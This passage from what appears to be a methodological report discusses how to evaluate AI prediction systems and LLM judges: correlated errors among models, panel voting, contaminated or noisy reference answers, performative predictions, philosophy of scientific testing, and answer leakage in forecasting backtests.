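On the first leaderboard, the models' accuracy predicted this overlap better than whether they came from the same company. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models.

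Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of ten-option questions. If they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/9 = 64.4% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.30. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also detects similar patterns of doubt.)

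Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They checked whether question difficulty could explain the trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Another possible explanation is that more accurate models have learned to rule out implausible options, which would concentrate their mistakes on a few tempting ones. Measured similarity would then rise even if the models had no particular flaw in common.

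This similarity affects how models grade each other. In the same study, nine models judged written answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the answers could be checked, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

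### Models from different developers

A natural way to look for independent judges is to choose models from different families, meaning different developers' product lines. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They used the probes described earlier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity.

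The average error correlation was higher for pairs of judges within a family than for pairs from different families, at 0.36 versus 0.26 with one type of probe and 0.42 versus 0.35 with the other. But the rate of false agreement, in which both judges accept a false claim, differed little. It was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first type of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second.

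False agreement would be substantial even if the errors were independent. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. With the first type of probe, independent errors would have produced a false agreement rate of about 5%. Correlation added 4.9 points within families and 3.8 points across them. False agreement was therefore about one point higher within families than across them, while the rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. When the comparison included only models of similar size, the difference in correlation within and across families was no longer statistically significant.

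Gorbett and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' written yes-or-no answers, after adjusting both to accept claims equally often. The first type of probe reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

Knowing who developed two models can also be a poor guide to how much their errors overlap. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the models.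 Anyone choosing a second judge would do better to measure the error rates and overlap for the actual pair.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also reports that models group by ability more than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, its measure of similarity counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Two models that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80% of them, so strong models will look alike whether or not they share errors.

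### Panels and their best members

If judges' errors overlap heavily, a vote may be no better than the best judge alone. The table gives the results of six such comparisons. The first three test sets are Kohli's inference tasks. In RewardBench, judges pick the better of two responses. HumanEval+ is a set of programming problems, for which *LLMs as a Jury* grouped programs that behaved identically and took one from the largest group.

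| Test | Models | Panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, main set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Inference, third set | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 4 | 90.9% | 93.3% |

The panel loses in five cases and wins one by a margin too small to be meaningful. Correlated errors are one reason, and unequal ability is another, because a plain vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's. In the Colombian law test, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above the average for all 15, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best.

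Unequal ability does not fully explain this, though. On the main inference set, Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, and the panel improved only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone did slightly worse than the unweighted vote.

In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would achieve 98.7% on the same measure, so the result doesn't support the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

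### When agreement between models works well

*LLMs as a Jury*, published in July 2026, provides the strongest evidence for panels. In its main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers then solved the problem once each, without seeing the 12 solutions. The method selected the solution whose final answer matched the most answers from these three models.

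The study compared this method with a majority vote among the 12 solutions and with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. It used competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and two years of AIME) and graduate science questions (GPQA). Each percentage is how often a method selected a correct answer.

| Test (problems) | Agreement across models | Vote among the 12 | Best trained verifier |
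|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 96.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| GPQA (198) | 35.9% | 33.3% | 32.3% |

Agreement across models matched or beat every verifier on all four tests, although it needed no training. Its lead over the best verifier was always small, and on MATH-500 and GPQA that lead could be due to chance. The AIME sets are so short that the 20-point lead over the vote in 2024 amounts to six problems.

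Errors by these models had an average correlation of 0.47 between families, higher than in Kohli's panel, so four of the models are worth only about 1.7 independent votes. But errors in repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.68, and by the same formula even 32 such answers are worth less than 1.5 independent votes. When the models simply answered the AIME 2024 problems, a vote among four different models got 70% right, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 answers from Qwen3-235B.

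The results are therefore compatible with the table of panels and their best members. The table compares a vote with the best single model, which nobody can identify without trusted answers, whereas *LLMs as a Jury* mainly compares agreement with other methods that do not need answers to the problems at hand. The paper acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

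The number of plausible wrong answers also matters. Error correlation measures how often models are wrong on the same question, but their agreement misleads only if they give the same wrong answer. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, but on a problem whose answer could be any number, they may give different answers, which shows that at least one of them is wrong.

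*LLMs as a Jury* expresses this in a formula. Let s be the probability that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. The probability that all M models agree on that answer is

sᴹ × P(all M models are wrong).

Under the study's assumptions about how difficulty varies, four models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, are all wrong on about 11% of questions. At that same correlation, they all give the same wrong answer on 7.5% of questions if s is 0.9, but on only 0.1% if s is 0.3.

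The measured results partly fit this explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The four models' most common answer was wrong on 26 of the 60 AIME problems, but all four never gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question, all four gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. However, they also did so on 4.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench, another mathematics set, which is higher than the 3.0% for GPQA.

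The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on how much the models share their errors and how often they are right overall. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 92.5% on OlympiadBench, 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500, the vote was right on 95.6% of all problems, including those where the models disagreed.

Some of the advantage on AIME 2024 may have come from adding models that were better at those problems than Qwen3-235B. To separate diversity from ability, the study compared panels of different models with repeated answers from those same models, which kept average accuracy equal. The diverse panels scored 12 to 17 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −1 and 4 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA, so the benefit of diversity is not dependable.

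Finally, the panel members solved the problems themselves instead of grading someone else's work. Models can share biases when grading that they would not show when solving. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested three models from different developers on valid but unconventional solutions to simple equations, and each model wrongly rejected 76% to 85% of them.

### Errors in the trusted answers

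All these measurements depend on the answers the evaluator treats as correct. If even a few questions are mislabelled, accurate judges all appear to be wrong on them, which can make independent judges look closely related.

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, are each wrong 10% of the time, and err independently. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, each judge will appear to be wrong 14% of the time, and both will appear to be wrong on 5% of the questions. Their measured error correlation will be 0.25 instead of 0. Nine such judges would then seem equivalent to only three independent judges, even though all nine err independently.

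Kohli's main test set may have this problem. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of the set on which people disagreed most, and 22 had an answer marked correct that fewer than half the people chose. Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

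The same problem arises when models give numerical scores. Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants matched job descriptions, and defined each model's error as its rating minus a human's. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. But both models' errors are calculated from the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating shifts both in the same direction and raises the correlation.

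On six GPQA questions in *LLMs as a Jury*, the four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. On inspection, two of the six answers were correct, but the automatic grader had failed to recognise them. On another question, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The study's MMLU-Pro results also call for caution, because the panel's vote was right on only 46% of the questions, while Goel and colleagues recorded 51% for the much older Llama-3.1-70B on a large subset of that benchmark. If the grading or the set-up caused some of these failures, the models were unanimously wrong less often than the study reports.

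The questions that every system got wrong are worth inspecting because they contribute heavily to the correlation, and there are usually few enough to check quickly. The Colombian law test had five such questions out of 305. One concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. Another question, which only one model answered correctly, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

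## The conditions an outcome must meet

The answers an evaluator trusts can be wrong, so the evaluator has to check them as well as the system. An outcome makes a good test if it meets seven conditions. An evaluator can rarely tell from the accuracy figure alone that one of them has not been met.

### The outcome was not in the training data

The developer must not have used the outcome, or anything that reveals it, to set the model's parameters or to choose between versions of the model. Otherwise the model may recall answers instead of predicting them. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the test items and is right on 60% of the others. It scores 72% on the test but will be right only 60% of the time on new cases.

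Philosophers of science have a similar condition for theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), evidence is "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the evidence is old. Astronomers knew the details of Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained them, but he did not use them to construct general relativity. A backtest relies on the same idea, since its outcomes are old but the model has supposedly never used them.

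A theorist who already knows a result may tailor a theory to it without realising. Developers who know how past events turned out could do the same when they choose training data or decide which version of a model to keep. A live test rules this out because the outcome is not yet known when the model makes its prediction.

The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober about why it matters whether data were used to build a theory. Real data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the errors. Suppose Penny builds a theory from half the data and accurately predicts the other half, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If an evaluator can inspect both theories and compare their fit and complexity, it makes no difference how each was built. If the evaluator cannot do this, Penny's successful prediction is evidence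 that she did not overfit, which Annie lacks. People who evaluate another company's AI model usually cannot inspect it in this way.

An evaluator can look for memorisation by comparing a system's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, or by running a lookup program like the one Graber and colleagues wrote for drug binding. A lower score after the cutoff suggests memorisation, though later events may simply be harder to predict.

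### The outcome's errors are unrelated to the system's errors

All measurements contain some error, but an anchor is contaminated if it tends to be wrong on the same items, and in the same direction, as the system. For example, clumping molecules can cause false results in some screening tests. Such a test is a contaminated anchor for a system trained on results from similar tests.

Independent errors in an anchor do less harm to a comparison between systems, but they distort estimates of shared error. In the earlier notation, judge j gives an answer the score q + c + uⱼ (true quality, shared error and private error). Suppose the anchor gives q + η, where η is random noise. The evaluator subtracts the anchor from the score and gets

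apparent errorⱼ = c + uⱼ − η.

The noise η is the same for every judge, so it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that this noise adds its full variance to the apparent shared error and leaves the disagreement between judges unchanged.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If the anchor contains part of c, the subtraction removes that part and the judges look better than they are. The table shows both effects for nine judges whose errors have a shared variance of 0.4 and a private variance of 0.6.

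| Anchor | Apparent shared variance | Apparent error correlation | Apparent effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Independent noise with variance 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Contains half the shared error | 0.1 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| Contains all the shared error | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two effects can also cancel. An anchor that contains half the shared error and has independent noise with variance 0.3 would give the correct figure of 0.4 by accident.

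A second anchor can remove the independent noise. The evaluator calculates one judge's apparent errors from the first anchor and another judge's from the second, then takes the covariance of the two sets. If each anchor's noise is unrelated to the other's and to the judges' errors, only the variance of c remains. In simulations by Afrin and Shihab, a single noisy anchor inflated the estimated error variance of the panel's average by roughly the variance of the noise. With two anchors, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625.

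The method fails if the anchors share mistakes with each other or with the judges. If two language models serve as anchors and each contains half the judges' shared error, the calculation detects only a quarter of that error's variance. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a separate AI judge. For drug binding, an evaluator might combine an assay with a crystal structure, which would show whether a molecule that appears active sits in the protein's active site.

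Good pairs of anchors are hard to find outside areas with checkable answers. When Afrin and Shihab compared two AI anchors from different model families, the anchors' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems, the guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error variance included an allowance of about 0.61 for sampling error, far larger than a typical estimate of 0.017. The researchers calculate that a useful limit would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

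Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure contamination instead of assuming that there is none. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors. Let T be the variance of true quality, C the variance of the judges' shared error, and β₁ and β₂ the covariances of the two anchors with that shared error. The model then implies that

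- the covariance between two judges is K = T + C;
- the covariance between the judges and anchor 1 is M₁ = T + β₁, and for anchor 2 it is M₂ = T + β₂;
- the covariance between the two anchors is P = T + β₁β₂/C.

These are four equations with four unknowns, and solving them gives

T = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

For example, if K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1.1, then T = 0.3/0.3 = 1. It follows that C = 0.8, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.4, so both anchors are contaminated.

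Sunkavalli also simulated the common practice of trusting one anchor and using it to check another. The second anchor's errors had a true correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. The estimate of this correlation was 0.502 when the trusted anchor was clean, but fell to 0.270 when the trusted anchor had a contamination of 0.4. At a contamination of 0.6, the estimate was −0.002, so the second anchor looked clean even though it was badly contaminated.

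The formula works only if all judges respond equally strongly to quality and to the shared error. If they do, every pair of judges should have the same covariance, and Sunkavalli checks this before using the formula. Both real panels failed the check. The panel of three people who rated 431 stories had a variation score of 0.589, above the limit of 0.247. The panel of six language models from six providers, which judged 499 mathematics and science items, scored 0.175, above the limit of 0.064.

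Sunkavalli applied the formula to the six models anyway, using artificial anchors with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The clean anchor looked almost completely contaminated, and the last figure is impossible for a correlation. Evaluators do not yet have a reliable formula for estimating contamination, so the best evidence that an anchor is independent comes from how people produced it. The people producing an anchor should work without seeing any model's output and use a method that does not share the training data's known weaknesses.

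### The prediction does not change the outcome

The prediction should not affect the outcome. Rainfall meets this condition, but many social outcomes do not. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast changes the economic activity it describes. Such a prediction is called performative, and it can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

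Suppose a video site promotes a video more prominently when it predicts a larger audience. If the site predicts that a share ŷ of visitors will watch, the actual share is 0.05 + 0.8ŷ. A prediction of 60% leads to an audience of 53%, so an evaluator would record an error of 7 percentage points. Without any promotion, only 5% would have watched and the prediction would have been wrong by 55 points, so most of its apparent accuracy comes from the promotion.

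Suppose a navigation service predicts how long it takes to cross a bridge. If it publishes nothing, the crossing takes 20 minutes. If it publishes a prediction of ŷ minutes, drivers respond and the crossing takes 45 − 0.5ŷ minutes. Publishing a prediction of 20 minutes therefore attracts so many drivers that the crossing takes 35. The service correctly predicted the crossing time without publication, but an evaluator would record an error of 15 minutes.

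A published prediction can influence the outcome and still come true. In the bridge example, a prediction of 30 minutes leads to a crossing of exactly 30 minutes. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a prediction exists whenever the outcome lies in a fixed range and responds continuously to the prediction. On a plot of the outcome against the prediction, with both running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the two are equal at that point. Accuracy therefore cannot show that a prediction didn't influence the outcome. Calibration cannot show this either, because *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that are calibrated and also influence outcomes.

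Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 by letting the data depend on which model a developer deploys. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use their framework to split a deployed model's error into two parts:

error after deployment = error on current data + change in error caused by deployment.

A developer can reduce the first part by learning to predict the world as it is, and the second by steering people towards the predictions. In the video example, the error on undisturbed visitors is 55 points, and promotion lowers it by 48 points to 7.

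Testing the deployed model on fresh data may not reveal the problem. Repeated retraining can produce a model that best fits the data its own deployment generates. Every new test then supports keeping that model, even if another would do better once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

The surest way to prevent predictions from affecting the outcome is to keep them sealed until the outcome is known. If the system is already in use, an evaluator can withhold its predictions in randomly chosen cases and compare the outcomes with those in the other cases. This comparison treats the prediction as a possible cause of the outcome, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) does. One of its examples is the property site Zillow, whose house price predictions affect sale prices.

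In medicine, withholding a warning may be unethical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness to prevent it, so a useful warning can look like a false alarm. Hospital alerts for sepsis have this problem, for example. A hospital can avoid it by running a new system silently for a trial period while doctors continue their usual care.

### The outcome could have gone against the prediction

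At least one possible result must count as a failure, and a system without skill must have a good chance of failing. The prediction "markets may be volatile this year" doesn't meet this condition because it fits almost any set of prices. Predicting every day that a rare event will not happen is more specific but still easy. If the event happens on 2% of days, the prediction is right 98% of the time.

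Philosophers have debated since the nineteenth century whether a successful prediction supports a theory more than a fact the theory was adjusted to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has a reliable method.

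The timing itself may not matter. Marc Lange pointed out that if the 99 tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, people would trust both forecasts of the next toss about equally. John Maynard Keynes earlier argued that hypotheses proposed before the data usually have other reasons behind them, and that these reasons provide the extra support.

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, focuses on whether scientists needed the evidence to fill in a gap in the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. The completed theory is bound to fit that pattern, but it also predicts the pattern from a single slit, and that prediction could fail. By contrast, a creationist who says that God placed each fossil in the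 rocks can fit any fossil record by treating each new fossil as another detail of the creation.

The main objection to use-novelty is that evidence can support a claim built from it. Colin Howson gives the example of drawing many tickets from an urn and using the share of black tickets to estimate the share in the whole urn. The draws are excellent evidence for the estimate. Worrall replies that there are two kinds of support. The draws support the estimate for someone who already accepts that the urn contains a fixed mixture and that the draws are fair, but they do not test those assumptions. Similarly, a model's training data help to select the best parameters if this kind of model suits the problem. A correct prediction on unused data is also evidence that this kind of model suits the problem.

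Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, proposes a different criterion, under which a claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have revealed any flaws in it. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement, the result is "bad evidence, no test". Using the same data to build and test a claim can be acceptable on this view. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average exam score from the individual scores has built the claim from the data, but the claim could hardly have passed if it were false. Worrall objects that this is a demonstration and not a test, because no result of the calculation could have contradicted the claim it produced.

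The best-known objection to severe testing concerns base rates. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 forecasting systems are skilled, and all of them take a test that 95% of skilled systems and 5% of unskilled systems pass. About 10 skilled and 50 unskilled systems will pass, so most of the systems that pass this demanding test have no skill. Mayo answers that how well a claim has been tested is a separate matter from how probable it is. Dethier reviews the dispute and finds that Howson's version of the objection misunderstands classical statistics, and that Peter Achinstein's refined version depends on largely undefended assumptions about what people want from a test. But Dethier doubts that Mayo's own arguments would persuade anyone not already sympathetic.

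Mayo (2025) also discusses a more general objection from Bayesians, that what the test might have shown no longer matters once the data are in. The two sides disagree less about how to design a test. A Bayesian would also prefer the test in the example above to one that most unskilled systems pass, because a pass multiplies the odds that a system is skilled by 19 (95% divided by 5%). An evaluator should therefore work out in advance how often an unskilled system would pass, and should consider how common skilled systems are before trusting a system that passes.

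### Someone else applies a rule fixed in advance

Before the outcome is known, the evaluator should write down what will count as the prediction coming true, which source will be used to check it, and on what date. A person or instrument independent of the system should then apply the rule. Suppose a system gives an 80% probability that a company will release a product by the end of June, and on 20 June the company gives an early version to 50 customers. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.04 if this counts as a release and 0.64 if it doesn't, so anyone who decides what counts after seeing the forecast can choose whether it scores well or badly.

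Choosing the question afterwards causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Leslie Kish's 1959 description of a study that compared many infant-care practices, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. If an investigator tests 100 independent correlations, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false finding is over 99%.

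Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a rule, and a public record lets readers judge the change. Sunkavalli registered a criterion for how accurately the formula should estimate the contamination of the worst anchor. When the estimate failed to meet it, Sunkavalli replaced the criterion with a range of 0.4 to 0.85 and recorded the change before the final analysis. The final estimate of 0.56 falls within the new range, but because the record includes the earlier failure, readers know to give this success little weight.

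A system should not grade its own predictions, because it may repeat its mistakes when grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the language models they tested marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes themselves. To check a rule for judging outcomes, an evaluator can ask two people to apply it separately, without seeing the predictions, and count how often they disagree. The evaluator can also keep dated copies of the rule to show whether anyone changed it.

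### Nobody selects cases by how they turned out

The evaluator should decide which cases to include before seeing the results and then report all of them. Leaving out failures can make a useless model look accurate. A model that guesses between two equally likely answers will be right on about 100 of 200 cases. If the evaluator leaves out 90 of its 100 failures, its measured accuracy rises from 50% to 91%.

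Mayo describes a model developed by researchers at Duke University to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient's tumour. Over 100 patients signed up for clinical trials based on it between 2007 and 2010. A student had warned that the developers removed over half the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer centre, applied the method with training and test data properly separated, its predictions were no better than chance. The developers replied that Baggerly and Coombes had not used their method.

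Excluding a case after seeing the result is sometimes justified. In 1919, astronomers photographed a solar eclipse to test whether the sun bends starlight as much as general relativity predicts. They obtained two sets of results that supported the theory and a third, from Sobral in Brazil, that appeared to contradict it. They discarded the third set because heat had damaged a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mayo defends this decision, while Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate reasons to question it. An evaluator can avoid most such disputes by setting the grounds for exclusion in advance and reporting the score with and without the excluded cases.

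Cases can also go missing without anyone removing them. Doctors usually take biopsies only when something looks suspicious, so a tumour that both the doctor and the AI tool overlook may never enter the test. To detect missing cases, an evaluator can compare the number of predictions with the number of outcomes. Suppose a system made 1,000 predictions, 800 of them have known outcomes, and 640 of those 800 were right. Its accuracy is 80% on the known cases, but on all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 64%, if the other 200 were all wrong, to 84%, if they were all right.

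### The outcome measures what users care about

An outcome can meet all the other conditions and still be the wrong one for the decision. In the health care organisation that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, managers piloted five AI tools whose developers had promised impressive results, and several did extremely poorly. The researchers advise buyers to find out what a developer used as the correct answers, as the managers did with a mammogram tool.

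Evaluators often measure something quick in place of the outcome they want to know. For example, a laboratory can measure binding long before anyone knows whether a drug helps patients. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with binding at 0.6, and binding correlates with benefit to patients at 0.5. If the predictions are related to benefit only through binding, they correlate with it at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99. Evaluators can narrow this range only by measuring the final outcome in at least some cases and comparing it with the predictions directly.

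### Applying the conditions

A test is worthless if no result could have counted against the prediction, if the system trained on the same outcomes it had to predict, if its developer decided afterwards what would count as success, or if someone removed an unknown number of failed predictions. Milder versions of these problems, such as training on similar cases or openly changing a rule, weaken a test but don't make it worthless.

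A test can partly meet the conditions on correlated errors, influence over the outcome and relevance to users. If two systems differ greatly in accuracy, a slightly contaminated anchor will probably still rank them correctly. Violating these conditions makes a test worthless only in extreme cases, such as when the anchor contains all of the system's errors or the prediction fully determines the outcome.

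The table applies the seven conditions to five anchors. The market price is a share price some weeks after the prediction. For the machine-checked proof, a program tests a system's claim that a mathematical statement is true by checking every step of the proof against fixed rules of logic.

| Condition | Market price | Expert's label | Laboratory assay | Machine-checked proof | Another model's verdict |
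|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in training | Yes, if later than training | If new and unpublished | If new or undisclosed | If no proof was available in training | Doubtful, as training data overlap |
| Unrelated errors | Yes for the price itself; less so as a guide to true value | Doubtful, as experts and models can share misconceptions | Mostly, apart from known artefacts | Yes, once the formal statement is right | Usually not |
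| Unaffected by the prediction | Only if traders do not act on it | Only if the expert does not see it | Yes | Yes | Only if the model does not see it |
| Could go against it | Yes, if the forecast gives a figure or range | Yes, if the expert is free to reject it | Yes | Partly: a failed proof does not make the statement false | Weakly, as similar models accept the same mistakes |
| Rule fixed and applied by others | Yes, with a named exchange and date | With written criteria | With a threshold set beforehand | Yes, if people fix the formal statement first | With fixed instructions and a separate model |
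| No selection by result | If failed companies stay in the sample | If experts also label unclear cases | If inactive compounds count | If failed attempts count | Yes, if it judges every case |
| What users care about | For investors, yes | Partly, as it is an opinion | Partly, as binding is not benefit | If the formal statement says what users meant | Rarely |

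## Keeping the answer hidden from the system

A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known, so the evaluator has to keep those answers out of the system's memory and out of everything the system can look up. This isn't necessary in a live test, because nobody knows the answer yet.

### Live tests and backtests

The main drawback of a live test is the wait for results. FutureX, a live benchmark for forecasting agents (language models that can search the web), publishes new questions every week. The organisers of FutureX return results about two weeks after submission, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). Other live questions take months to resolve. Scores from different periods are also not comparable because the questions differ, according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng,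 2026). The agent in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks of FutureX.

A live test also needs a strict deadline. For ForecastBench, another live benchmark, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* excludes forecasts completed late, since the agents could have found the outcomes by searching. The deadline must come before the outcome becomes public, but not necessarily before the event. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask as of 1 July 2026 how fast the UK economy grew from April to June. The quarter had ended, but the official estimate did not appear until 13 August.

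A backtest gives results at once, so a developer can change the system and test it again the same day. But it can only use events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Backtesting with LLMs*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes its own methods and puts this usable period at a few months. Testing on events from a year ago would require an older and weaker model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the period is shrinking, because cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and developers replace models sooner. A short period also limits the test to short-range forecasts, and accuracy on those may be a poor guide to accuracy on forecasts several years ahead.

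A live test with recorded predictions can establish that the system had no published answer to find, while a backtest can only show that the evaluator looked for leaks and closed the ones they found.

### How answers leak into a backtest

A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. A system that knows it is taking a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Test designers can prevent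 this by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. They also trained a small 2021 language model to predict the answers from the wording alone. It was right on over 80% of the yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. It scored 55% and 59% on questions that people had written in advance for the forecasting sites Metaculus and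 Manifold.

Questions generated from news also miss some cases. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero. Wang and colleagues try to avoid both problems by choosing events from calendars and news published before the forecast date. For regular statistics, they set the threshold by applying a fixed rule to earlier values. They acknowledge that some questions in their first release were still written with the outcomes visible.

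A system that can search the web may also find the answer there. Restricting results by date doesn't always prevent this, because the search engine may have the wrong date for a page, the page may have changed since that date, or its sidebar may show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize. Search can also turn up human forecasts of the same question, which the system can copy.

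Even if every page was published before the cutoff date, later events can affect how a search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned articles on US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues consider these results strong hints of leakage but not proof.

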